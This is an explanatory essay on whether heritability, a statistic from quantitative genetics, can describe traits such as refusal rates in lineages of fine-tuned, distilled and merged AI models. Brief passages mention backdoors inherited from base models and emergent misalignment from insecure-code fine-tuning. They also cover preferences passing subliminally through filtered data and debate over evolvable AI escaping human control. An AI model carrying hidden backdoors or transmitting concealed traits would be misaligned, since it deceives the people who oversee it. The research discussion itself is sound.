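# Does heritability apply to AI models whose variation is designed?

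## Heritability and how derivative models are made

Heritability is a statistic from genetics that measures how much of the variation in a trait within one population is associated with inherited differences between individuals. Breeders use it to predict how much a herd will improve if only the best animals reproduce, and behavioural geneticists estimate it from twins. Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher introduced the concept in the early twentieth century, according to *Heritability in the genomics era* (2008), a review by Peter Visscher, William Hill and Naomi Wray.

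Developers often make an artificial intelligence model by modifying a trained one, the *base model*, to give it new skills or behaviour. Other developers then build on the resulting *derivative model*, forming a chain or tree of descent called a *lineage*. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced such family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. Researchers can score each model on a behaviour, such as the percentage of harmful requests it refuses. This *trait score* varies between models much as height varies between people, so one might ask how heritable refusal is. The question is difficult because the variation in derivative models comes largely from developers, who choose the parent, the training data and often the trait they want. Variation in organisms comes from undirected mutation and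 the random shuffling of parental genes.

### The variance of a trait and its parts

The variance of a trait is the average squared difference between each individual's score and the population mean. Elementary accounts split the variance of the observed trait, V(P), into a genetic part V(G) and an environmental part V(E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry warns that real populations rarely satisfy so simple a sum, and that population geneticists use a fuller one:

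V(P) = V(G) + V(E) + 2Cov(G,E) + V(G×E)

Cov(G,E) is the gene-environment covariance, the tendency of certain genotypes to occur in certain environments. If plants with genes for large size also root in richer soil, heights vary more, and if they root in poor soil, heights vary less. V(G×E) is the variance from gene-environment interaction, which occurs when the effect of a genotype depends on the environment. For example, one variety may grow taller than another in warm soil but shorter in cold soil. Lewontin, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, reprinted from 1974), also separates out a residual for measurement error and "developmental noise", the chance events during growth that make even genetically identical individuals differ.

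Heritability is a ratio of two of these variances. Broad-sense heritability, H², is V(G)/V(P) and counts all genetic variance. Narrow-sense heritability, h², is V(A)/V(P), where V(A) is the additive part of V(G), the variance that comes from each gene variant adding its own average amount to the trait. The rest of V(G) comes from the effects of particular combinations of variants. Under dominance, for instance, a plant with one copy of the tall variant can grow as high as a plant with two.

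*Heritability: A Counterfactual Perspective* (2026) uses two small cases to show how much H² and h² can differ. Both cases involve two genes, each present or absent with equal probability. If each gene adds its own amount to the trait, H² and h² are equal. If the trait rises by an amount β only when both genes are present, H² is 3β²/(3β² + 4). An additive formula can capture only two thirds of the genetic variance in this second case, so when β = 2, H² is 0.75 and h² is 0.5.

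Breeders and evolutionary biologists are mostly interested in narrow-sense heritability (h²), because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of gene variants. Each parent passes on only one of its two copies of each gene. A model that starts from a copy of its parent's weights inherits every combination intact, as a plant grown from a cutting does. Broad-sense heritability is therefore the closer counterpart for such a model.

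### How geneticists estimate heritability

For most of the twentieth century, geneticists could not read genotypes directly, so they inferred heritability from how much relatives resembled each other. *Model based heritability scores for high-throughput sequencing data* credits Wright with one classical approach, the regression and correlation of relatives, and Fisher with the other, the analysis of variance.

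Fisher's approach compares siblings. A breeder mates each of many bulls with randomly chosen cows and checks how much more alike the calves of one bull are than calves in general. Two calves with the same father and different mothers share, on average, a quarter of the additive variance, so four times their correlation estimates h². The arithmetic is more direct with inbred animals. *Modeling the quantitative nature of neurodevelopmental disorders using Collaborative Cross mice* compares lines of mice, each made up of nearly genetically identical animals. It estimates V(G) as the mean square between lines minus the mean square within lines, divided by the average number of mice per line. The within-line mean square is subtracted because line averages differ a little by chance even when genes have no effect. H² is V(G) divided by the sum of V(G) and the within-line variance. This is the closest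 biological design to a set of derivative models grouped by their base. One weakness is that the effects of anything else the members of a line share, such as a cage or a diet, count as genetic.

Wright's approach compares generations by plotting each offspring's score against the average of its two parents' scores and fitting a line. Under the right conditions, the slope of that line estimates h². With a slope of 0.8, parents who average 10 cm above the mean have children who are 8 cm above it on average. A regression on a single parent measures only half the heritability, as *Heritability of plumage colour morph variation in a wild population* notes for Australian magpies, because the other parent contributes half of the genes. Most derivative models take all their weights from one parent, so this halving doesn't apply to them. Even in organisms, the sibling (variance) and parent-offspring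 (regression) methods are not equivalent and may give different estimates, as *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* cautions.

Breeders then use the estimate in the breeder's equation, R = h²S. S, the selection differential, is the mean of the chosen parents minus the mean of their whole generation. R, the response, is the mean of the offspring minus that same generation mean. If a herd averages 100, the chosen parents average 110 and h² is 0.4, the calves should average 104. Breeders can also divide an observed R by S to get the "realized" heritability. Heritability is a share of variance, so a high value does not mean that parents hand on most of the trait. This follows from Lewontin's argument that dividing up variance differs from analysing causes.

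### How developers make derivative models

A language model is a network of numerical weights, often billions of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the network predicts text well. The first and largest round of training, called pretraining, produces the base model. The *recipe* is everything a developer sets when turning that base model into a derivative: the data, method, settings and stopping point.

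Fine-tuning is the most direct method. The developer continues training from the base weights on a smaller dataset, such as questions with sample answers. According to *Inherited Weights* (2026), this usually changes a small fraction of the information in the weights, and the derivative keeps most of the base's knowledge and cultural defaults, the tokenizer that cuts text into units, and possibly hidden backdoors.

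The developer chooses the dataset and the settings that control how strongly training changes the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives one such recipe for two Alibaba models, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. The data consist of code examples, insecure in one version and secure in a control version. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, starts at 0.0002 and falls linearly, and the model trains on four examples at a time and goes through the data once. The same recipe can evidently affect different base models quite differently. When the researchers applied it to a third model, DeepSeek-V3.1, its score on a measure of robustness fell from 4.08 to 2.66 with the insecure code and to 2.63 with the secure code. Because the secure code lowered the score as much as the insecure code did, they interpreted the drop as a general sensitivity of that model to fine-tuning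 and left it out of the main analysis.

The Qwen recipe also uses a *low-rank adapter*, often called LoRA, for "low-rank adaptation". Full fine-tuning can change every weight. With an adapter, the developer freezes the base weights and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The network adds their product to a frozen weight matrix W₀, so the new matrix is W₀ + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the full matrix. The developer chooses which parts of the network receive an adapter and sets the rank, which limits how complex the change can be.

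In *distillation*, a student model trains on outputs generated by a teacher model. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, used distillation to build lineages of models. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and had each copy continue 30,000 sequences of random numbers. A filter removed every answer that contained words. A fresh copy of the original model then trained on the remaining numbers and produced the numbers for the next generation. They repeated this up to the tenth generation.

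When developers train a student model on data from a teacher, they choose the teacher, the prompts, the filter and the model that the student starts from. The student gets its initial weights from that starting model and only its training data from the teacher, so it is unclear which of the two is its parent. The adapter's rank can also affect what passes to the student. Vo and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Nief and colleagues in which a teacher's preference passed to a student through unrelated data. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and it peaked at rank 8 for a preference for cats and at rank 64 for owls.

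*Merging* needs no further training. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define it as combining the weights of several trained networks into a single network. It works best among relatives. Two networks trained separately from scratch may carry out the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging them mixes parts that do not correspond. Models fine-tuned from one base keep the order they started with. The practice grew from averaging fine-tuned copies, so-called model soups, to "task arithmetic", as *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging* (2026) recounts. *ResMerge* (2026) gives the formula for the latter:

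W(merged) = W₀ + λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)

Each Δ is the difference between one fine-tuned model and the shared base W₀, and the developer sets the coefficient λ. When λ is zero, the result is the base. In tests on Qwen models with 14 billion weights, *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger coefficients raised accuracy and made the answers longer.

The choice of merging method also partly determines how closely a merged model resembles its base. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) compared several methods and found that task arithmetic gained steadily over the base as more models were merged, while Model Stock kept both weights and performance close to the base. Merging is also the only method here that gives a model several parents by design. Laufer and colleagues found that in Hugging Face family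 trees without merges, no model has more than one parent.

### A proposed mapping and a worked table

The obvious way to apply heritability to models is to treat the base weights as the genotype, the training recipe as the environment and the random seed as developmental noise. This proposal needs testing, and there are alternatives. *PhyloLM* (2024) likens contexts to genes and the tokens a model generates to alleles, the variants of a gene.

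The seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. It affects fine-tuning through the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*). Its influence can be sizeable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning with five seeds and found that accuracy on the most sensitive language task had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.22).

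Variation between seeds is not always pure noise, though. In the owl experiments, each teacher's seed also determined its 90 training examples, so part of the variation that looks like chance came from differences in data, which the mapping assigns to the environment. The filter removed between 3.5% and 39% of the outputs from six of the eight teachers, and more than 97% from the other two.

As a hypothetical example of the mapping, two base models, A and B, each go through two recipes, and the trait score is the percentage of harmful requests the resulting model refuses. Itzhak and colleagues ran a real experiment with this design, using two pretrained models, two instruction datasets and three seeds for each combination.

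| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Base B | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Mean | 80 | 60 | 70 |

Suppose developers assign the recipes evenly, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the population, and seeds and measurement add no noise. The calculation is a standard two-way analysis of variance, which *TabReliBench* (2026) applies to a complete array of models and datasets. The grand mean is 70. Models from base A average 10 points above it and models from base B average 10 points below, so the variance associated with the base is the average squared deviation, 10² = 100. The recipe means also lie 10 points above and below the grand mean, so the recipe accounts for another 100.

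Adding these effects to the grand mean gives every score exactly, so the interaction is zero. Base A under recipe 1, for example, scores 70 + 10 + 10 = 90. The covariance between base and recipe is also zero, because each base receives each recipe equally often. As a check, the four scores differ from the grand mean by 20, 0, 0 and −20, and the average of the squared differences is 200, the sum of the two parts.

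The *variance share of the base*, the fraction of the total variance that lies between families with different bases, is then 100/200 = 0.5. The sibling method gives the same figure. In repeated draws of two derivatives of the same base, with each recipe picked independently, the two scores correlate at 0.5. This correlation doesn't need to be multiplied by four, because the two derivatives share all their base weights. Seed noise with a variance of 18 would raise the total to 218 and lower the share to 0.46.

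On the proposed mapping, 0.5 is the broad-sense heritability of refusal in this population. But developers wrote the two recipes that produce results 20 points apart, and chose to apply each one equally often to both bases. Does the 0.5 describe the models or the developers' choices?

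## What "random" means in quantitative genetics

Whether that 0.5 describes the models or the developers' choices depends on what chance contributes to such an estimate in organisms. Geneticists call four things "random". Mutations arise independently of what an organism needs. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, a process called segregation. Researchers sample families at random so that their results apply to the whole population, and they assign environments at random so that organisms with good genes don't also tend to get good conditions. Designing the variation can remove one of these kinds of randomness without removing the others.

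### Mutation without regard to need

A mutation is random in the sense that its usefulness does not make it more likely. Some mutations are still more likely than others, since some parts of a genome mutate more often and most mutations with any effect are harmful. But a drought does not raise the supply of mutations for drought resistance, so progress towards resistance has to come from selection among the variants that happen to exist. Because mutation is not directed towards the trait a breeder wants, the breeder's equation can leave it out of a forecast for one generation.

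Language models can vary in this way too. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, built very small models that reproduce through a text, called the genome, which is also a program. The surrounding software runs the program, which trains a new model on the genome. The software then samples a text from the new model, choosing each character by a weighted draw, and this text becomes the next generation's genome. Mutations are errors in the draw. In one test, the genome included comments that each model copies but the program never runs. One offspring had "evs." instead of "ever" in a comment, and all 20 of its children inherited the misspelling.

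These errors are undirected. In the simplest version, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and the errors in the others all broke the program. Hintze then started a population of 100 from a deliberately poor copier, which produced exact copies only 5.5% of the time. Every model had the same amount of computing, so models that copied accurately and used less computation left more working offspring. After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had risen to 92%, mainly through two mutations that each deleted a line break by accident. A large language model had written the first genome, so variation can be undirected even when the ancestor is designed.

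Part of the mutation process can also be designed. Another of Hintze's genomes contained a table of 64 letters that controlled an agent in a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. The program trained each new model on copies of the genome with about one in 16 of these letters swapped for a random one, so offspring varied mostly in the table. The designer chose where mutations fell and how often, but selection still had to find which letters helped, and it reached a perfect score after 107 steps.

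In another version, the models copied and mutated their own weights. At the highest of four mutation rates, 12 of 100 populations stopped mutating because a copying error had disabled the line of code that changed the weights. If every member of such a population descends from one model, V(G) is zero and so is heritability, even though every offspring is a perfect copy of its parent.

Fine-tuning works differently because it calculates each adjustment of the weights to reduce the error on the developer's examples. A developer who wants more refusals supplies examples of refusals. A whole generation of models can therefore move in one direction without selection. Hintze calls copying the weights and then fine-tuning the copy "Lamarckian", after the biologist Lamarck, who proposed that organisms pass on what they acquire during life, but did not test it.

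Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, ran lineages of this kind. Each child started from its parent's adapter and trained on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 examples of skills its lineage had already learned. After six generations, lineages that never merged with others had a mean accuracy of about 0.80 across the six skills. Gilestro eliminated no lineages in this experiment, so the improvement came from training rather than selection.

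### Do changes to architectures behave like mutations?

Spiro (2026) argues in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* that engineers' changes to the layout of networks follow the same statistical laws as mutations. The evidence comes from 935 ablation experiments in 161 publications. In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one component of a network, keep everything else the same and measure the change in performance. Of the 568 complete removals, 68% lowered performance, 19% were neutral and 13% raised it. Spiro reports that the distribution of these effects has much the same shape as the distributions for mutations in fruit flies and yeast.

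Most of the biological data in this comparison is reconstructed. Measurements of individual mutations were available for only one virus and one bacterial gene, so Spiro generated artificial samples for the other organisms from published summaries. The comparison of shapes also rescales each distribution to the same mean and spread, which hides the fact that 68% of changes are harmful in networks but 52% in fruit flies.

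Spiro also fitted a curve to the harmful effects, with a shape parameter that is lower when more of the effects are tiny. The parameter for networks was 0.65, which is above the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6 that Spiro claims it falls within, although its confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.72 overlaps the top of that range. In the paper, 68% of complete removals were harmful, compared with 72% of replacements with a simpler component, although Spiro claims that removals do more harm, as another parallel with biology.

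An ablation is also a poor stand-in for a mutation. Researchers usually remove a part from a finished design to show that the part was worth including. If most removals do harm, finished designs contain few useless parts. That is weak evidence of how often developers' new ideas fail, since many failures are never published. The share of beneficial changes also depended on how Spiro collected the data. It was zero among the 140 experiments gathered by hand and 15.3% among the 795 that a language model extracted from papers. In organisms, 1% to 6% of mutations are beneficial, and Spiro interprets the higher overall share in these experiments as the advantage of directed search.

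Spiro concedes that small changes to ordinary software have a similar distribution of effects, so the shape might be common to anything built from modules. But even a perfect match would not make developers' changes random in the relevant sense, because the distribution describes how large the effects of the available changes are, not how developers choose among them. One developer might test 100 changes and keep the 13 that help, while another picks a change by lot. They draw on the same distribution, but only the second developer produces variation that doesn't depend on what is needed.

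### Segregation and the resemblance of relatives

Geneticists call the sum of the average effects of an individual's gene variants its breeding value, A. For a child of two parents:

A(child) = ½A(mother) + ½A(father) + M

M is the deviation caused by which half of each parent's genes the child happened to receive, and it is why brothers and sisters differ. It averages zero, and its variance is half of V(A) if the parents are not inbred and mate at random.

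The covariances between relatives follow from this. A child and its mother share ½A(mother), and the father's contribution and M are unrelated to her, so their covariance is ½V(A). Calves that share only a father have ½A(father) in common, so their covariance is ½ × ½ × V(A), or ¼V(A), which is why the sibling method multiplies their correlation by four. If V(P) is 100, V(A) is 40 and the calves' environments are unrelated, the half-siblings' covariance is 10 and their correlation is 0.1. Multiplying by four gives the correct h² of 0.4.

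Geneticists therefore know these fractions in advance from segregation. The same half and quarter apply to the additive variance of milk yield and of height, because alleles are drawn the same way whatever the trait.

Fine-tuning involves no random draw like the one in segregation. Rainey (2023) points out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that AI devices can reproduce merely by transferring algorithms from one device to another. The coefficient for two models fine-tuned from the same base is therefore 1 instead of a half or a quarter, and we can determine it without appealing to segregation.

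Distillation has no coefficient that a researcher could know in advance. Hintze trained a student model with random starting weights on text sampled from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small pretrained model that had also learned to produce a genome. After two billion tokens, the student copied the genome almost exactly, but its benchmark scores exceeded chance by only about a third as much as its parent's. How closely the student resembled its parent depended on the trait and the amount of training.

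Distillation involves real chance because the student is trained on only a finite sample of its teacher's output. In Gilestro's idealised model, a student reproduces the frequencies in its sample exactly. If diversity is the probability that two items drawn from the model differ, each generation keeps a fraction 1 − 1/n of it on average, where n is the number of samples. With 200 samples, the loss is 0.5% per generation. This is the formula for genetic drift, the chance loss of variants in a small population. The networks Gilestro trained departed from this formula in opposite directions. Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training samples and lost diversity more slowly, while an image network concentrated on its most common outputs and lost it faster. A learner can therefore add a systematic bias even when the sampling is random.

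### What merging puts in place of segregation

Merging resembles sexual reproduction more than fine-tuning or distillation does, because a merged model has several parents. Suppose that trait scores were additive in the weights, so that a model halfway between two parents scored halfway between them. An equal merge of parents scoring 90 and 50 would then always score 70. Children of two organisms with those breeding values would also average 70, but they would vary because of the Mendelian sampling term, M. If V(A) is 200, M has a variance of 100, so the children's breeding values have a standard deviation of 10. Merging has no M, so equal merges of the same parents are identical.

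Gilestro compares averaging to blending inheritance, the old view that offspring are a mixture of their parents. In 1867, Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that, under blending, every cross would halve a rare advantage until it disappeared. Merging randomly paired models would similarly reduce the variance in their scores. The average of two unrelated scores has half the variance of a single score, so a variance of 200 would fall to 100 after one generation and 50 after two.

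The standard estimators would also disagree. In this example without noise, offspring always equal the average of their parents, so the slope of offspring on that average is 1. Merges that share one parent but have different, randomly drawn partners have a covariance of ¼V, where V is the variance among the parents. The variance among the offspring is only ½V, so the correlation is 0.5. The half-sibling formula multiplies this by four and gives a heritability of 2, which is impossible for a share of variance. Multiplying by four is correct only when segregation restores the variance that averaging removes.

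Developers do not have to use equal shares either. In his six-generation experiment, Gilestro tried mixing ratios of 50:50, 30:70 and 70:30, kept whichever scored best on 20 validation questions per skill, and measured the result on 60 other questions per skill. For additive parents scoring 90 and 50, the three ratios would give 70, 62 and 78, so a search without errors would always choose 70:30. With only 20 questions, a score near 78% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the search would sometimes choose the wrong ratio. Siblings might then differ because of errors in a short test rather than a draw with known odds.

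The rule for accepting a merge mattered more than the ratio. Mean accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27 in lineages that had to merge with a contemporary every generation. In another version, a merged candidate replaced the parent only if it did better. The share of merges refused rose from 0.44 to 1.00 over six generations, and final accuracy was 0.792, almost the same as without merging. In the additive example, this rule would refuse the merge at once and keep the parent scoring 90.

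A model's score is not an additive function of its weights, so a merged model can do much better or much worse than both of its parents. Gilestro trained pairs of image classifiers on different classes until each had forgotten the other's and scored about 0.50 overall. Averaging their weights produced a model that scored 0.955. In a test with language models, two parents had learned to sort lists in opposite directions when the question did not specify one. Each parent scored between 0.23 and 0.25 on the conflicting task, and the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs.

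The accuracy lost in a merge is partly predictable. Across 39 pairs of specialist models, merges tended to lose more accuracy when the two parents more often gave different answers to the same questions (a rank correlation of 0.45). The distance between the parents' weight changes had no detectable association with the loss. The outcome depends on which parents a developer combines, so it is closer to an interaction between genes than to chance in segregation.

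### Random families and random environments

Mutation and segregation happen without a researcher, but researchers carry out random sampling and random assignment. A breeder who picks 50 bulls by lot from a herd of 5,000 can use the variance between their families to estimate the variance in the whole herd. If the breeder picks the 50 most famous bulls, the estimate describes those bulls and perhaps few others. Random assignment is used to remove gene-environment covariance. A farmer who gives the best feed to the most promising calves creates this covariance, and assigning the feed by lot makes it zero on average.

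Both procedures are possible with AI models. A laboratory can use a lottery to pick base models from a list and to assign recipes to them, even if its staff designed every recipe. It can also remove the covariance without a lottery by applying each recipe to each base equally often, as in the worked table. Public collections of models have neither safeguard, because developers choose which bases to build on and what to do with them.

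### Breeders and developers

Heritability is compatible with deliberate choice, since geneticists developed the breeder's equation for people who choose. Whether it applies depends on which part of the process they choose. *Optimizing progeny allocation strategies in breeding schemes while updating genomic prediction models* describes an "AI breeder", a program that advises human breeders on how to divide the next generation among the available crosses. The program receives the plants' genotypes, traits and recombination rates, and it can change the allocation but not the recombination rates. Breeders choose the parents, but segregation determines which alleles each offspring inherits.

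*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 article by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, made the comparison between AI development and breeding prominent. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control weakens. The philosopher Maarten Boudry draws a similar line between domestication and blind evolution in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He argues that the danger depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

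Asking who controls reproduction makes sense when the worry is that AI might escape human control. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even a breeder scenario can go wrong, because breeders judge complex systems by their observed behaviour and can miss rare catastrophic failures. But the definition of a breeder scenario doesn't specify where the variation comes from, and heritability depends on that. A laboratory that copies models with random errors and keeps the best ones fits the definition, and so does a laboratory that writes training data to produce the behaviour it wants.

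The researchers who proposed the concept recognise the second possibility. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their view that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes that other lineages have already evolved.

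Variation can be designed in biology too, because plant breeders can now make deliberate genetic changes. *Bibliometric‐Based Analysis of Global Trends and Collaborative Networks in Plant Genetic Engineering* describes gene editing as the "proactive creation of variation". But an edited plant still has two copies of each gene, and the edited variant segregates like any other in later crosses. A fine-tuned model instead passes on the developer's change together with everything else.

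| Practice | Choice of parents | Source of the change | Left to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle breeding | Breeder | Mutation and segregation | Which genes each calf receives |
| Gene editing in plants | Breeder | Editor, then segregation | Which offspring receive the edit in later crosses |
| Hintze's genome replicators | Selection on copying | Copying errors | Which characters change |
| Fine-tuning | Developer | Training on chosen data | Effects of the seed |
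| Merging with a tested ratio | Developer | Choice of partner and ratio | Errors in the validation score |

### When many deliberate choices look random

The best defence of applying heritability to AI models is that a population of models reflects the choices of thousands of developers, not one. In *Darwin's LLMs*, bturtel describes developers running millions of experiments and fine-tunes that each produce slight variations. One developer wants a legal assistant, another a character for a game and a third a better translator of Finnish. Their reasons might have nothing to do with the trait under study. Statisticians often treat the sum of many unrelated causes as chance, even when the causes are deliberate choices.

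This argument works only if d, the change a developer makes to a trait (the offspring's score minus the parent's), behaves like undirected mutation. That requires the average of d across developers to be close to zero. It also requires d to be unrelated to the base model, since otherwise the population will have a base-recipe covariance. A larger population makes neither condition more likely to hold. If developers who want permissive models tend to choose permissive bases, ten thousand developers will show that tendency more clearly than ten.

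Having many models helps only to average out chance differences in individual choices, and only when developers choose independently. Suppose that d has a standard deviation of 10 points and that 10,000 developers each make one model. If their choices are independent, the average of d has a standard error of 0.1 points. If any two developers' changes correlate at 0.1, perhaps because they use the same popular datasets, the standard error is about 3.2 points, roughly the same as with ten independent developers.

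There are good reasons to expect such correlations. Spiro lists 14 features of network design that different groups invented three to five times each, but acknowledges that researchers read each other's work and attend the same conferences, so the inventions may not be independent. Gilestro notes that most models in public repositories derive from a few foundation models, and that training data produced by other models now dominate the documented methods for aligning frontier models. Two developers who have no contact with each other may therefore be using data produced by the same model.

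The defence is more plausible for traits that nobody is trying to change. Refusal of harmful requests is a poor candidate, since many developers deliberately raise or lower it. Average sentence length might be a better one, at least among developers training models for unrelated tasks. Even then, an unintended side effect can shift a trait in a particular direction. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, showed a similar loss of robustness whether it was trained on secure or insecure code.

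A researcher who knows each model's parent can check some of this. The average of d should be near zero, it should be about the same for high-scoring and low-scoring parents, and models by developers who share a dataset should resemble each other no more than models by developers who don't. If a trait passes these checks, the researcher can reasonably treat the developers' changes as undirected variation for that trait and that population. The checks do not supply the fractions that segregation provides, so for distilled and merged models the researcher still has to measure how much of the trait a parent passes on.

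## What counts as genotype and what as environment

To measure how much of a trait a parent passes on, a researcher first has to decide what the parent contributes. The proposed mapping treats the base weights as the genotype and the recipe as the environment. This is clear enough for one generation of derivatives, but it becomes ambiguous when another developer builds on one of them, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the next model starts from those changed weights. A dataset of refusals is therefore part of the environment of the model that trains on it, but that model's derivatives inherit the dataset's effects.

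### Acquired changes that become inherited

This ambiguity is mostly absent in animals. The biologist August Weismann distinguished the germ line, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, from the soma, the rest of the body. Changes in the soma do not reach the germ line, so Weismann concluded that acquired characteristics could not be inherited, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* (2012) recounts. A calf on rich feed grows larger, but the feed doesn't change the genes the calf later passes on. Geneticists can therefore count feed as environment in every generation, provided they allow for other ways it can affect offspring, such as through a mother's milk.

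Fine-tuned models have no such barrier, which is why Hintze called the process Lamarckian. The label is a little loose because, as Bonduriansky and Day (2009) note, Lamarck originally meant changes that result from using or not using an organ, whereas a developer imposes fine-tuning from outside. *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, is a closer parallel because an experimenter designed the inherited change. Researchers altered the structures on its surface by microsurgery, and its offspring inherited the alteration without any change in the DNA.

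Some changes to a model's behaviour stay in the equivalent of the soma. A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, affects the model's answers but not its weights, so a model derived from those weights doesn't inherit it. A derived model does inherit a low-rank adapter if the developer has added it to the weights, but if the developer keeps the adapter in a separate file, anyone can discard it and return to the original weights.

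In organisms, acquired changes also tend to fade. Epigenetic changes, which alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, are generally less stable than genetic ones and persist for a limited number of generations. A model's weights contain the effects of the original training and of every later round of fine-tuning in the same numbers. Later training may overwrite some of these effects, but a computer copies the older and newer ones equally exactly.

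### Two answers from the same population

The worked table of refusal rates shows how much the definition matters. Suppose developers build new models on all four derivatives in the table, and each new model scores 5 points above or below its immediate parent with equal probability, independently of everything else.

| Founding base | First recipe | Immediate parent's score | Descendants' scores |
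|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90 | 95, 85 |
| A | 2 | 70 | 75, 65 |
| B | 1 | 70 | 75, 65 |
| B | 2 | 50 | 55, 45 |

The average is still 70. The variance among the four parents was 200, and the new changes add 5² = 25, so the total variance among the descendants is 225.

If the genotype is the founding base, there are two families, with averages of 80 and 60. The variance between them is 100, and the heritability is 100/225 = 0.44. If the genotype is the immediate parent's weights, there are four families, with averages of 90, 70, 70 and 50. The variance between them is 200, and the heritability is 200/225 = 0.89.

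Both calculations are correct. Their numerators differ by 100, the variance due to the first recipe. A researcher who traces descent to the founding base counts that recipe as environment, and one who traces it to the immediate parent counts it as genotype. The higher figure therefore includes variance that developers created on purpose.

Each figure is useful for a different decision. A company choosing between bases A and B, with no control over how others modify them, would want to know that the founding base accounts for 44% of the variance two steps later. A developer choosing which of the four derivatives to build on would find the 89% figure more useful.

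The gap also widens with every generation. If each further round adds an independent change of plus or minus 5 points, the total variance after ten rounds is 200 + 10 × 25 = 450. The founding base then accounts for 100/450 = 0.22 of the variance, and the immediate parent for 425/450 = 0.94. A researcher who treats the founding base as the genotype would report that heritability had halved, while one who uses the immediate parent would report that it had risen, although developers had done the same thing in every round.

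### Weight ancestry and trait ancestry

Both definitions assume that a model descends from another by starting with a copy of its weights, but distillation can pass on a trait without copying weights. For example, Hintze's student model started from random weights and acquired its parent's ability to copy the genome. We therefore have to distinguish between *weight ancestry*, which links a model to the one whose weights it started from, and *trait ancestry*, which links it to the one it got a particular behaviour from.

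Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a test for weight ancestry that needs only the two models' weights. It applies to networks made of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. For each block, they multiply the weight matrices together to get a square matrix, M. Training gives M a component along the identity matrix in unrelated networks too, so they subtract that component:

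R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix. They then compare the remainders, R, from matching blocks of the two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The lineage score is the average similarity over all blocks.

They tested the score on small GPT-2-type language models with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple stories. The results below come from three original models they had held back for testing.

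| Relation to the original model | Pairs compared | Mean lineage score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 0.980 |
| Adapter added to the weights | 3 | 0.998 |
| Distilled into fresh weights | 3 | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |

By weight ancestry, a distilled student is as unrelated to its teacher as a model trained independently. Three original models are a small sample, but the gap is very large. Public models gave a similar result. Compared with Meta's Llama-2-7B, its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna-7B scored 0.996, while seven independently trained models with the same architecture scored 0.0004 or less. CodeLlama-7B scored only 0.336 after extensive further pretraining, so weight ancestry can evidently weaken even when the line of copied weights is unbroken.

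A simpler comparison of weights can miss ancestry, because a developer can reorder a network's hidden units without changing what it computes. In fine-tuned versions of four public models, reordering removed more than 93% of the ordinary cosine similarity between their weights and those of the base model, but left Thakur and Khoury's score unchanged. The score can also reflect partial ancestry in merged models. In tests on small networks, it rose with the share of the weights that came from the reference model (a rank correlation of 0.96).

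None of this shows which traits a model inherited. The distilled students agreed with their teachers on the most likely next token 79% of the time, only 1.4 points more often than independently trained models did, so the experiment is good evidence that distillation leaves no trace of weight ancestry but weak evidence that traits pass through data. Hintze's student is better evidence that they do. A high score doesn't show that two models behave alike, either. Llama-2-chat scores 0.995 against its base, even though Meta had trained it further to hold conversations and turn down some requests.

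The two kinds of ancestry can also give the same models different family trees. In the owl experiments by Vo and colleagues, all the students are siblings by weight ancestry, because each began as a fresh copy of the original model. But they form a chain of up to ten generations by trait ancestry, because each model passed its preference for owls to the next through the numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. The lineage score could not reveal this chain because it is symmetric and shows only that two models are related, not which came first.

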